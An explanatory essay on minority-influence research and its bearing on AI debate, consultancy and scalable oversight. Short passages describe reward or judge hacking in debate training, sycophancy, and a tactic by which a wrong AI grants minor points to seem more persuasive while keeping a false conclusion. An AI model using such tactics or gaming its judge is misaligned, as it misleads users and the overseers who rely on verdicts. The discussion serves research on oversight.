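# How a persistently consistent AI dissenter shifts human judgment, and what that means for AI debate

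## What minority influence and AI debate are

Minority influence is the change that a smaller number of members bring about in a group's judgments by disagreeing with it. Social psychologists have studied it since 1969, when Serge Moscovici and two colleagues had confederates call blue slides green in front of people who could see that they were blue. Moscovici wanted to explain how a person or school of thought with no authority or credibility sometimes convinces everybody else, and he proposed that they do it through tenacity. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) traces the question to the history of science.

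A chatbot can also keep disagreeing for as long as the user is willing to continue. A steady AI dissenter is an AI that disagrees with a person or group and keeps its position through repeated exchanges. Some researchers deliberately build this persistence into AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Moscovici's theory should be relevant to both cases, but it describes how people respond to other people, not to AI systems.

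### Majorities, minorities and two kinds of change

Earlier research studied majorities. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, six to eight confederates gave false answers about which of three lines matched a given line, and one uninstructed participant answered near the end of the row. *The power of social influence*, a later replication, reports that Asch's 123 participants erred an average of 36.8% of the time on trials where the group was wrong.

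Participants in Asch's experiments had reason to go along with the majority because the others might know better and because standing out is unpleasant. A minority can't appeal to either motive, since its members are too few to look like good evidence and agreeing with them makes a person stand out. Moscovici concluded that any effect minorities have must be of another kind, and the field came to distinguish compliance from conversion. Compliance is a change in what someone says in public without a change in what they believe. Conversion is a change in private belief, which may appear late, or on related questions before the one being argued over. Moscovici associated compliance with majorities and conversion with minorities.

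Because of this distinction, experimenters had to change their methods, since they would miss conversion if they recorded only what people said in front of the group. Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, describe three ways to detect it. Experimenters can collect answers in private, ask again later, or look for indirect change, which is movement on a related question that the dissenter never argued about. In some of their studies, the minority argued about abortion, and participants filled in a questionnaire that also covered contraception.

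### Conversion theory

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, describe minority influence as a process that begins with conflict. People expect to agree about something as plain as the colour of a slide, so a member who keeps giving the same minority answer and will not compromise comes into conflict with the rest of the group. The others also feel conflict within themselves, because they now have to take seriously an alternative to their own judgment.

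They then try to explain why the dissenter is so steady. The easy explanations discredit the dissenter, who may have bad intentions or bad eyesight, or may have misunderstood the task. If none of these fits, the remaining explanation is that the dissenter has a clear view and is committed to it.

At that point attention moves to the issue itself, a process Moscovici and Personnaz call validation. People consider that the strange answer might be partly true and check it against the slide, the text or the facts. Moscovici and Personnaz thought that someone who disagrees with a majority instead wonders why everyone else sees it differently, and compares their own answer with the others' without looking hard at the slide again.

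Public and private answers can now differ. Most people do not openly side with the minority during the discussion, because doing so would make them deviant. But they have spent the discussion trying to see what the dissenter sees, and when they later judge alone they may judge differently, possibly without noticing the change. Mugny and Pérez add that rejecting a position properly requires going through its arguments, and people can absorb those arguments while preparing to refute them.

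Other psychologists doubt that minority influence needs its own theory, and Butera and colleagues review several of the alternatives. Bibb Latané and Sharon Wolf argued that influence grows with the number of people exerting it, though each additional person adds less than the one before, so a minority has the same kind of influence as a majority, but less of it. According to John Turner's self-categorization theory, disagreement unsettles people only when it comes from someone they consider part of their own group, so an AI they consider an outsider should have little influence, however consistent it is. Charlan Nemeth agreed that minorities influence people in a distinct way, but expected them to make people think more broadly about the problem, which might lead people to a correct answer that the dissenter never proposed.

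### Five predictions for a steady AI dissenter

Applying conversion theory to machines requires the large assumption that observers infer conviction from a machine's consistency as they would from a person's. If that assumption holds, five predictions follow.

1. Consistency raises influence. Consistency means holding the same position across time and challenges; it is a fact about behaviour and says nothing about being right. The conflict lasts only while the dissenter holds out, and nobody infers conviction from an answer that comes and goes. An AI that keeps its position over several exchanges should therefore move people more than one that gives way and then returns to its first answer. Butera and colleagues stress that perceived consistency does the work here and mere repetition does not. Answers that vary with some visible feature of the question can look more principled than one answer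 to everything.

2. The effect is larger on private or indirect measures than on public answers. The theory explains this gap by the social cost of openly joining the deviant side. It is unclear what it costs a person to agree openly with a chatbot, and in a one-to-one chat there may be no audience at all. If the cost is small, the gap should be small too.

3. The effect can appear late. Checking takes time, and people do it more freely once the quarrel with the dissenter has faded. Moscovici and Personnaz expected more change after the dissenter had left the room than before. An experimenter who asks for opinions only at the end of a chat could find no effect and wrongly conclude that there was none.

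4. The effect weakens when the dissent looks rigid. This sits awkwardly beside the first prediction, and Mugny (1975), in *Negotiations, image of the other and the process of minority influence*, tried to reconcile the two by separating how a minority opposes the prevailing norm from how it negotiates with the people it hopes to win over. A dissenter can be unbending in the first and accommodating in the second, for instance by declaring itself "rather" in favour on some points where a rigid dissenter is "absolutely" in favour on all of them. Mugny and Pérez draw influence as an inverted U against conflict: with too little conflict nobody bothers to think, and with too much people stop listening. They also allow more bluntness to a minority that people count as one of their own. An AI presumably starts as an outsider, and so has less room for it.

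5. The effect weakens when observers can explain the steadiness by bias, an assigned role or programming. Moscovici and Personnaz took this danger seriously enough to design around it. The earlier experiments used two confederates because people could write off a single one as an eccentric. In 1980, with only one confederate, they told participants that other people had given the same answer before. Mugny and Pérez use the word "psychologization" for explaining a position by the personality of whoever holds it, and they treat it as a form of resistance, because attention stays on the source and never reaches the issue.

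Machines and people seem most likely to differ on the fifth prediction. Observers have to work to find a reason to discredit a human dissenter, but they can easily discount an AI's dissent by assuming that a company trained it that way or that it was instructed to argue that side. Adding a second AI may not help as adding a second confederate did, since two copies of one model are hardly independent. However, some observers might take an AI's consistency as better evidence than a person's, because a machine has no pride to protect and no reputation in the group.

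### AI debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries only to improve its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of the passport, because the agent who gains by raising it will do so. The method depends on the empirical claim that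 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for a computer. The analogy replaces the human judge with a fast checking procedure H. If one agent offers an answer x to a question q and H checks it, the pair can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to verify. If a second agent looks for a flaw y, the question becomes whether there is an answer x that H accepts whatever objection y the opponent finds, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀). With enough turns and perfect play on both sides, H can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. People are not fast checking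 procedures, and real models do not play perfectly.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge asks questions until ready to decide. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues devised it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The assigned answer is right half the time, a deliberately harsh split, since a real assistant may well be right more often. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so that a round contains as much argument as a round of debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also examines open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

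Consultancy is close to how most people encounter AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the consultancy judge's position. Consultancy also resembles Moscovici's situation more than debate does, since a debater faces an equal opponent and no majority. But the fifth prediction applies here, because a judge who knows about the coin flip has a good explanation for the consultant's firmness that has nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

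### Why the verdict matters

A judge's verdict can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where developers adjust a model so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used verdicts directly as rewards in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their judge, a weaker AI model, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the agent called Alice, Alice received 0.75 and its opponent received 0.25. With human judges, developers commonly train a second model to imitate the judges' ratings and use its output as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

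A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's systematic mistakes. Kenton and colleagues call this reward hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term judge hacking. Michael and colleagues describe a simple case in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, so training produces models that merely sound truthful. Similarly, if judges gave extra credit to whichever side never wavered, training on their verdicts would produce models that never waver, whether or not they are right.

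Conversion theory complicates that worry because it predicts that a minority has the least influence on immediate answers to the question being argued, and a debate verdict is such an answer. A judge who changes their mind a week later, or on a related question, has already given the reward, so training would not reward that influence. Anyone who checks a debate system only by its verdicts would also miss it.

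### Sycophancy and stubbornness

Training on human approval has a better-known side effect, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to give a user's opinion more weight than the evidence for it deserves. Many researchers trace it to raters who reward agreement, though Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think this account overemphasizes the user's approval. They see sycophancy as a fault in how models revise their answers when new information arrives, which any model needs to do. A strongly sycophantic model cannot be a steady dissenter, because it gives in at the first objection.

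Stubbornness is a model's failure to change its answer when given good reason to. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it alongside sycophancy. In an invented example, a model on its own dates a treaty to 1840. The user insists on 1850 without giving a reason, while a document in the same prompt supports 1860. Answering 1850 is sycophantic, answering 1840 is stubborn, and answering 1860 is a successful update. Under this definition, the conflicting documents contradict the facts by design, so a model can score as stubborn even when its answer is correct.

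By Shapira and colleagues' standard, updating is warranted when the new information or argument justifies revising the answer. They judge a revision by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A model that keeps its answer when a user merely insists is therefore not stubborn, even if the user happened to be right. Until someone presents evidence, though, an observer can't distinguish that model from one that would keep its answer against any evidence.

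## The blue-green slide experiments on consistent dissent

In the first minority-influence experiment, confederates called one blue slide after another "green" without giving reasons or answering objections. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux published the experiment in 1969 as *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority*. Because the confederates did little besides repeat their answer, the experiment is close to a pure test of consistency. But it doesn't settle what consistency is, since a person could be consistent by saying one word 36 times or by applying one rule to 36 different cases. Charlan Nemeth and Gabriel Mugny took up that problem in the following years.

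### How the experiment worked

Four participants and two confederates sat in a row in front of a screen. The participants were all women, because the experimenters expected women to be more involved in judging colours, and they studied liberal arts, law or social science. According to *moscovici et al 1969*, a set of study notes on the paper, each group began by taking a colour vision test together. The test screened out anyone with abnormal vision and showed everyone that the others could see normally, so nobody could later attribute an answer of "green" to colour-blindness.

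The group then judged 36 slides, naming the colour of each and rating its brightness from 0 to 5. The experimenters used six different slides, all blue and three brighter than the rest, and showed the set six times in varying order. In the consistent condition, the two confederates called every slide green. In the inconsistent condition, they said "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times, in random order.

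The two confederates always agreed with each other in both conditions. *Rigidity and minority influence* (Papastamou and Mugny, 1985) calls agreement among dissenters synchronic consistency and steadiness over time diachronic consistency. The 1969 experiment varied only diachronic consistency, which is the only kind a single AI can show.

Some accounts give a total of 172 participants. That figure comes from counting four participants in each of the 32 groups that heard consistent confederates (128) and the 11 groups that heard inconsistent ones (44). It apparently leaves out the control condition, in which six people at a time judged the slides privately with no confederates present.

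The experimenters also varied the order in which the confederates answered and added pauses in some groups, but neither change made a difference. In 12 of the 32 groups, the confederates sat side by side and answered first and second. In the other 20, they answered first and fourth, so that the second confederate would seem to have reached "green" independently. Thirteen groups had two one-minute pauses, which might have made it easier for people to abandon their earlier answers.

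### The green answers

Participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time when they heard the consistent confederates, 1.25% with the inconsistent confederates, and 0.25% in the control condition. Butera and colleagues call the consistent minority's effect weak but statistically significant, and report that the inconsistent minority had no more influence than no minority.

Moscovici and Lage ran the experiment again in 1976 and added majorities, with four confederates facing two participants. Butera and colleagues report both sets of results:

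| Who said "green" | Green answers, 1969 | Green answers, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Inconsistent minority | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Consistent minority | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Inconsistent majority | not tested | 12.07% |
| Consistent majority | not tested | 40.16% |

The direction of the effect seems reliable. It appeared in both experiments, and Wood and colleagues found in a 1994 meta-analysis of 97 studies that minorities had influence when people perceived them as consistent. The control condition is a slightly awkward comparison because its participants answered privately, while the others answered in front of a group. The inconsistent condition doesn't have that problem, and it differs from the consistent condition by nearly as much as the control does.

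That gap is also wider than the number of "green" answers can easily explain. The inconsistent confederates said "green" two thirds as often as the consistent ones. If each "green" had had the same influence, participants should have answered "green" a little under 6% of the time, but they did so only 1.25% of the time. So the 12 "blue" answers seem to have further reduced the confederates' influence, perhaps by showing that they could see the slides like everyone else, which made "green" look like a guess or a joke.

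The effect was small, however. Even with two people calling every slide green, more than 90% of the participants' answers were correct. About a third of participants (32%) said "green" at least once. They called between nine and ten slides green on average, so they still contradicted the confederates about three times out of four. In 1976, an inconsistent majority got slightly more agreement than a consistent minority, which suggests that the size of the group mattered more than its consistency.

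The green answers were also concentrated in certain groups. In 14 of the 32 groups (43.75%), participants gave four or more green answers. *moscovici et al 1969* reports that 57% of participants, about two per group, gave the confederates' answer. That figure must describe only the groups that were influenced, since the share across all participants was 32%.

This bunching matters because participants could hear one another. Once a participant said "green", three people were saying it instead of two, and the third had no obvious reason to give an odd answer. A Macmillan psychology textbook cites research on juries in which a minority gained more influence by winning over a member of the majority than by starting with one more supporter. Some of the 8.42% may therefore reflect participants' influence on each other.

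It is unclear whether this makes the effect larger or smaller for someone talking alone with a chatbot. The effect should be smaller because no other participant can switch to "green" first. But the person also lacks the support of others who keep saying "blue", which each participant in 1969 had from three people. The closest human case is the later afterimage experiment by Moscovici and Personnaz, which paired one participant with one confederate. Green answers rose by about 5% and came from roughly five people.

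It is also unusually hard to change someone's mind about the colour of a plainly blue slide. Participants agreed with the confederates more often on the dimmer slides, where they were presumably less sure. The Macmillan textbook describes a related result from 1996, in which Italian students were less open to a minority on which country Italy imports most of its oil from than on which country it should import it from. Both results suggest that steady dissent has more influence when people can't simply check the answer. Most questions for AI debate are of that kind, since a judge who could check the answer would not need the debaters. But many of them have a factual answer, and the Italian result suggests that people resist minorities more on facts than on opinions.

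### The colour-threshold test

After the slides, a second researcher asked some of the participants to help with a supposedly unrelated study of vision. Ten groups took part. Cardboard screens separated the participants, and they wrote their answers down, so this time nobody heard anyone else's. They saw 16 disks from the Farnsworth test, a standard set of coloured disks for measuring colour vision. Three were clearly blue, three were clearly green, and the other ten were in between. Each disk appeared ten times, in random order, and each time the participants judged whether it was blue or green.

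The test measured where along this range a person stopped answering "blue" and started answering "green". Participants who had sat with the consistent confederates switched earlier than the control group, calling some disks green that people usually see as closer to blue, while those who had sat with the inconsistent confederates did not. The shift was larger among people who had never said "green" aloud. In the 1976 study, only the consistent minority moved the switching point, although both kinds of majority had won more public agreement.

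In the abstract of the 1969 paper, Moscovici and colleagues concluded that the participants' "perception code" had changed, not only their words. In 1980, Moscovici and Personnaz conceded that the results were "not entirely convincing", because someone who has just heard "green" dozens of times may use the word more readily for a borderline disk without seeing the disk any differently. They designed the afterimage experiment to rule out this explanation.

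The comparison between people who yielded in public and people who didn't is also weak because the experimenters did not assign anyone to yield or resist, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who felt torn about the slides but disliked standing out would have avoided saying "green" aloud during the session and then answered "green" on paper. That would fit conversion theory without showing that resisting the confederates caused the change.

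Even on the sceptical reading, some influence carried over to a different task, with a different experimenter and no confederate to please. The equivalent for a steady AI dissenter would be a user who rejects the AI's answer and then judges the next borderline case a little more as the AI would have. Even if only the user's vocabulary had shifted, that could still change how they classify things.

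### Repetition and pattern

In 1974 Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki tested whether repetition was what made the confederates persuasive. They mixed bright blue and dim blue slides in random order, and told participants to name all the colours they saw in a slide if they saw more than one. Butera and colleagues describe three ways in which the two confederates answered:

- They said "green" to every slide.
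- They said "green" to the bright slides and "green-blue" to the dim ones.
- They said "green-blue" to the bright slides and "green" to the dim ones.

Confederates whose answers followed the brightness of the slides led participants to give more green answers than confederates who only said "green". Participants also rated them as more confident, and as better than themselves at perceiving colours. *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, an online teaching article from Simply Psychology, reports that they influenced participants on about a fifth of trials, and that confederates had no influence when their answers had no such pattern.

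The change in the rules is the most likely reason that saying "green" every time worked in 1969 but not in 1974. In 1969 participants had to call each slide either blue or green, so someone who honestly saw green every time could only say "green" 36 times. In 1974 they could give a more precise answer, and someone who keeps using one word for visibly different slides when they could be more precise starts to look inattentive. Butera and colleagues similarly suggest that people may see mere repetition as rigidity.

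If observers are judging whether a speaker has a clear view, repeating one answer is good evidence when the question allows few others. When it allows more, a consistent pattern of different answers is better evidence, because it suggests that the speaker is still looking at each slide before answering.

Another possible explanation is that the patterned confederates were asking participants to accept less, since "green-blue" is nearer the truth than "green". A participant could agree with "green-blue" and still be calling the slide partly blue. But Simply Psychology reports that confederates had no influence without a pattern, which counts against this explanation because it suggests that a softer answer wasn't enough by itself.

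The two patterns described opposite effects of brightness on colour, yet both worked. Neither was accurate, because every slide was blue. Following a rule that visibly tracked the slides was enough to make the confederates look perceptive, even though they were wrong about every slide. Coherence therefore gives a dissenter more influence but doesn't make them more likely to be right. A judge who takes a coherent pattern as a sign of careful observation could be misled by anyone able to invent one.

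### Rigid and flexible minorities

Mugny moved the research from colour judgments to politics, where dissenters have programmes and slogans and many people dislike them. Papastamou and Mugny recall that the evidence for consistency had seemed straightforward until "a few inconvenient and apparently contradictory findings" turned up. Groups sometimes reject a member who keeps disagreeing. Butera and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Sharon Wolf in which consistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group could easily get rid of them. That condition applies to chatbots, which are easier to get rid of than most dissenters.

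Mugny separates opposing a norm from negotiating with people because he sees the majority as two groups. Some people have the power to set a society's norms, and the rest of the population grows up under those norms without having made them. A minority must be intransigent toward the powerful, or the population will not recognize it as an alternative, but it does not have to be intransigent toward the population.

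In experiments Mugny published in 1982, participants read texts from minority groups, including environmentalists, antimilitarists and xenophobes. The groups opposed the prevailing norm in every version. Mugny varied only the slogans, using the "absolutely" wording for rigid minorities and the "rather" wording for flexible ones.

Readers rated the rigid and flexible minorities as equally consistent, though they noticed that one was more rigid. This is probably the most useful result of the series, because it shows that a dissenter can soften its wording without seeming to waver. Mugny's flexible minorities kept one position throughout and varied how strongly they pressed it, whereas the inconsistent confederates of 1969 had switched between two incompatible answers for no visible reason.

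Flexible minorities generally had more influence than rigid ones on the questions that the texts argued about. The two styles generally had about equal influence on related questions, which served as indirect measures. In some of the studies, though, rigid minorities had less influence when the disagreement was especially obvious and readers could blame the rigidity on some peculiarity of the minority, such as its members' personalities.

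Some of the extra agreement with flexible minorities may reflect a more moderate request, a doubt that applies more strongly here than to Nemeth's experiment. A minority that is "rather" in favour of something is closer to the reader's own position than one that is "absolutely" in favour, so agreeing with it takes a smaller change of view. The roughly equal indirect influence fits this explanation fairly well, because a softer slogan would make it easier to agree with the text without making anyone think harder about the issue.

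### An AI that repeats itself and an AI that answers objections

Suppose an AI thinks a company's accounts conceal a loss, and a user disagrees. One version of the AI answers every objection by restating its conclusion. Another version keeps the same conclusion but responds to what the user says. It grants that one suspicious transaction has an innocent explanation and explains why the others are still suspicious.

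The 1969 experiment predicts no difference between the two versions, because both hold the same conclusion from beginning to end, and predicts that either would move the user more than an AI that wavers. It also predicts that most users with good grounds for their own view would keep it, at least for the length of the conversation. Its results don't cover an AI that changes its answer once and gives a good reason, since the confederates who said "blue" did so at random.

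Nemeth's results favour the version that answers objections. A chat resembles the 1974 experiment more than the 1969 one, because the AI can always give a more nuanced answer than a single word, and it will probably look rigid if it doesn't. Conceding a transaction might make the AI seem more confident, as the patterned confederates seemed more confident than those who repeated themselves. But participants could see the brightness of the slides, which the patterned answers followed. If the AI's concessions depend on something the user can't follow, such as an accounting rule it never explains, the user may see only an AI that is sure about some transactions and unsure about others, which would look more like the random "blue" answers of 1969.

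Mugny's results also favour that version, but only on the question under discussion. If the user later judged another company's accounts, the version that only restated its conclusion might have just as much effect, even if the user had found it tiresome and rejected everything it said. However, if the user put the repetition down to the AI's programming, much as readers in Mugny's studies could blame the personalities of the minority's members, the AI would lose influence on the question itself, and possibly on related questions too.

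The same results also predict that an AI that is wrong about the accounts would be more persuasive if it answered objections by granting a minor point while keeping its conclusion. Nemeth's confederates were wrong about every slide, and Mugny's minorities included xenophobes. The tactic works whether or not the conclusion is true, and a model can learn to use it.

All of these predictions go beyond the experiments in one respect, because none of the dissenters ever replied to anyone. The confederates in the colour experiments only named colours, and Mugny's participants read a fixed text. Nemeth's confederates responded to the slides, not to objections. An AI that answers an objection also gives the user new information, and the user may change their mind because that information is good rather than because of minority influence. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give both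 versions of the AI the same facts and arguments and vary only whether the AI later connects them to what the user has said. For instance, the repeating version could present all of them at the start.

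## Private, indirect and delayed change after dissent

Moscovici and Bernard Personnaz tried to improve on the colour-threshold test by using the afterimage, which let them measure what people saw without depending on the word "green". Their experiment became standard evidence that dissent changes beliefs more deeply than it changes answers, but it has held up badly. The better evidence comes from less striking studies, in which people refused to agree with a dissenter and then shifted on a related question.

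### The afterimage experiment

A person who stares at a coloured slide and then at a white screen briefly sees the complementary colour. This afterimage is yellow-orange after a blue slide and red-purple after a green one. Moscovici and Personnaz reasoned that someone who had come to see a blue slide as greenish would report a redder or more purple afterimage, while someone who had only started saying "green" would still report yellow-orange.

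The measure was hard to fake. Participants knew nothing about complementary colours, so they couldn't work out which afterimage would agree with the confederate. They never heard anyone name an afterimage colour, and they recorded their own in private on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple.

Each session put one student from the University of Paris in a dark room with one confederate, both of them women. It had four phases:

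1. For five trials, both wrote down the colour of the slide and the colour of the afterimage. The experimenter then handed out invented results from earlier participants. In the minority condition, 18.2% had supposedly seen green, like the confederate, and 81.8% had seen blue. In the majority condition, the two figures were swapped.
2. For 15 trials, both named the colour of the slide aloud. The confederate went first and always said "green".
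3. For another 15 trials, both went back to writing down the slide and the afterimage privately. The confederate then said that she had an urgent appointment and left.
4. The participant did five more trials alone.

In both the majority and minority conditions, participants therefore heard one woman repeat one word, and they learned only from a sheet of percentages which group she represented. An experimenter could do the same with an AI by telling users either that most experts share its view or that few do.

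Afterimages moved toward the complement of green in the minority condition, but not in the majority condition or in a control group that heard no answers. In a second experiment, with 14 people per condition, the average afterimage rating in the minority condition rose from 5.10 (about "red") to 6.35 while the confederate was present and 6.59 after she left. In the majority condition it fell from 5.06 to 4.71. Participants called the slide blue at least 90% of the time, and none admitted being influenced.

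This looks like pure conversion, since people seemed to see what the dissenter saw while still contradicting her. Moscovici and Personnaz more cautiously called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established". The evidence that her departure mattered is especially weak, because they compared each later phase with the first and reported no test of the last phase against the one before it. The further rise after she left was also only 0.24 of a point, in a small group whose members differed from one another by much more than that.

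### Attempts to repeat it

Two other teams published replications in the same issue of the journal. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with the majority as well as the minority. Sorrentino, King and Leo tested only a minority, and found the shift only among participants who had become suspicious of the experiment. According to Butera and colleagues, these results suggested that the shift happens because a bizarre answer makes people look harder at the slide, whoever gives it.

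Moscovici and Personnaz replied in a note that the majority's effect had appeared only after the confederate left, so her departure needed its own explanation. They added that even a complete failure to replicate would not show that majorities and minorities work the same way, because "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality." That may be true, but if a failed replication doesn't count against the theory, the original result is weak evidence for it.

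Looking harder could move the afterimage because the slide wasn't purely blue. The psychologist Robin Martin pointed out that it let through light well into the green part of the spectrum. The participants' first answers in the second experiment fit his objection. Before anyone had said "green" aloud, their afterimages averaged about "red", although blue's afterimage should have been yellow-orange. Someone who paid closer attention to such a slide might well see more of green's afterimage without having changed their mind.

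Martin (1995), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, repeated the experiment with an unambiguous blue slide. If attention was responsible, afterimages should now move the other way, toward the complement of blue. Participants who heard a confederate insist on "green" did report afterimages closer to that complement, with both majority and minority sources. Reported afterimages didn't move in a control condition without a confederate.

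Martin (1998) found another problem in five further experiments. Within each phase, reported afterimages gradually drifted toward the complement of green. A long phase after the influence attempt will therefore average closer to that color than a short phase before it, even if the attempt had no effect. Martin found shifts only when there were more trials after the attempt than before, and again found them with both kinds of source. He concluded that the method was a doubtful test of conversion theory.

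The drift can't fully explain the original results, because the second experiment had five trials in every phase and drift should have affected the majority and minority conditions equally. The groups were small enough that chance could reasonably explain the rest. Conversion theory predicts a shift with a minority and none with a majority, and neither Doms and Van Avermaet nor Martin could reproduce that result.

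### Looking again

Closer attention is still an effect of dissent, and other experiments suggest that minorities direct people's attention to the issue. Butera and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Personnaz and Guillon in which participants discussed abortion with confederates who disagreed with them, then listened to a recording and reported what they had been thinking at each point. Participants who had faced a lone dissenter had increasingly directed their negative thoughts at the content of the argument, while those who had faced a majority of three had increasingly directed them at their relationship with the others. This result is close to what Moscovici meant by validation, and it doesn't depend on an unusual measure of colour.

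Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) found that dissenters can prompt people to look again and find correct answers the dissenters never gave. They showed groups of six a figure and asked which of six more complicated drawings contained it. Three did, and one of those was obvious. Confederates in the groups always picked the obvious drawing and one difficult one, which in some groups was wrong. Participants copied both answers more often when four confederates gave them than when two did. But participants who heard two confederates found more of the correct drawings that the confederates hadn't picked, whether or not the confederates' difficult answer was right, and they didn't make more new mistakes.

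Consistency may earn a minority this attention simply because repetition gets it noticed, rather than because it conveys commitment. Sigall and colleagues (2006), in *Minority Influence Is Facilitated When the Communication Employs Linguistic Abstractness*, describe this newer account, in which people usually overlook minorities. A person typing to a chatbot is already paying attention to it, so the chatbot's persistence should add little unless the person also takes it as a sign of commitment.

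If dissent mainly makes people look again, its effect depends on how clear the material is. Martin's participants saw a plainly blue slide, and looking harder moved them further from the confederate's answer. A user who rereads a clear document because an AI keeps disputing it may likewise find better reasons for their original view. An ambiguous document is more like the 1980 slide, and rereading it will probably turn up something in the AI's favour.

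People may also decide that a dissenter's answer isn't worth checking. In 1984 Mugny ran a version of Asch's line-judging experiment that also measured latent influence, meaning influence beyond explicit agreement with the source. The minority had latent influence and the majority had open influence, as conversion theory predicts. He then repeated the experiment after telling participants that the task involved optical illusions and demonstrating some with a ruler. This time the majority had both kinds of influence and the minority had neither. Participants could assume that the minority had fallen for an illusion, so they had no reason to check its answer. Chatbot users can explain an AI's dissent in a similar way, since most have heard that chatbots make things up. If that explanation works as the illusions did, it should remove both the AI's direct and indirect influence.

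### Public, private and indirect answers

Most research on private change has used opinion questionnaires. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarizes the 1994 meta-analysis's findings on public direct, private direct and indirect measures. On direct measures, people give their opinions on the issue the source argued. On indirect measures, they answer questions that they hardly notice are connected to that issue. For example, if the source argued that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, an indirect question might be whether individuals are mainly to blame.

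| Measure | Minority compared with no message | Minority compared with majority |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, public | Small to moderate agreement | Majority had more influence |
| Direct, private | Small to moderate agreement | Majority had more influence |
| Indirect, private | Significantly more agreement than on direct measures | No difference |

The table supports only part of conversion theory. Minorities had more influence on indirect measures than on direct ones, but majorities had just as much indirect influence, so majorities do more than make people comply. People agreed with a minority about as much in public as in private. The minority had more influence only when people didn't realize that their answer had anything to do with it.

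Moscovici had explained the gap by the negative consequences of openly joining the deviant side. Wood and colleagues think instead that people don't want to see themselves on that side, even when nobody else will know. Their evidence is that people agreed less on direct measures than on indirect ones when the source belonged to an unusual social group, such as gay students or an international feminist organization. The gap disappeared when the minority was described only by its size, such as the 18% of the population who held some view.

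Wood and colleagues tested the idea further in 1996. In one experiment, people who defined themselves partly by not being like a certain minority moved away from their own opinion after learning that the minority shared it. They did this by reinterpreting the question, which is easier than it may seem. While preparing the research, the team had found that students took "I would not approve of a friend who took illegal drugs" to mean anything from privately disliking the habit to turning the friend in to the authorities.

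The lack of an audience in a one-to-one chat may therefore not close the gap between direct and indirect change. On Wood's account, the gap depends on whether the user minds being someone who agrees with a chatbot. A user who does mind could refuse to change their answer on the question itself, even in private, and still shift on related ones. A user who sees the AI as just another source of answers should show no gap. A user who strongly dislikes AI might even move away from an opinion on learning that the AI shares it. These are all inferences from human sources, and users will probably differ a good deal.

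The same meta-analysis linked minorities' influence to how consistent people perceived them to be. This link is hard to interpret, because someone who finds a speaker persuasive for other reasons may also come to see the speaker as consistent. Experiments that vary the behaviour itself, as the 1969 experiment did, avoid this problem.

### How influence reaches a related question

In 1987 Juan Antonio Pérez and Gabriel Mugny asked 165 Spanish schoolgirls, most of them opposed to abortion, to read a strong argument for making abortion available. They attributed the argument to a minority of women or a minority of men. When they attributed it to women, the girls' views on abortion did not clearly change, but the girls became more liberal about contraception, which the text had never mentioned.

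Abortion and contraception are obviously connected, so the girls could have worked out the principle behind the argument and applied it. Eusebio Alvaro and William Crano designed a 1997 experiment to rule that out. They used a statistical map of students' attitudes to find two issues that were linked without the students realizing it: gay people serving in the military and gun control. Students then read an argument against gay people serving, attributed to either a minority of fellow students or outsiders. Their opinions about military service didn't change, but those who thought the argument came from fellow students became less favourable to gun control.

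Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, explain results like this by a "leniency contract", an unspoken bargain between a group and its own dissenters. It works in five steps:

1. A member of the group disagrees with the rest. Throwing the dissenter out or shouting them down would damage the group, so the others hear them out, provided that the disagreement doesn't threaten the group's existence or what it stands for.
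2. In exchange, everyone understands that the majority isn't going to change its mind.
3. Since they have already decided not to change, the others don't bother to argue back very hard. Alvaro and Crano adopt the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people first accept what they hear and need further effort to reject it. Without that effort, much of the message goes in unchallenged.
4. Attitudes are linked in memory, so thinking about one activates its neighbours. The bargain protects the attitude under discussion, but nothing protects the neighbours, and they shift.
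5. If they shift far enough, the original attitude no longer fits with them. It may then change later on, to restore the balance. Crano and Chen reported this kind of delayed change in 1998.

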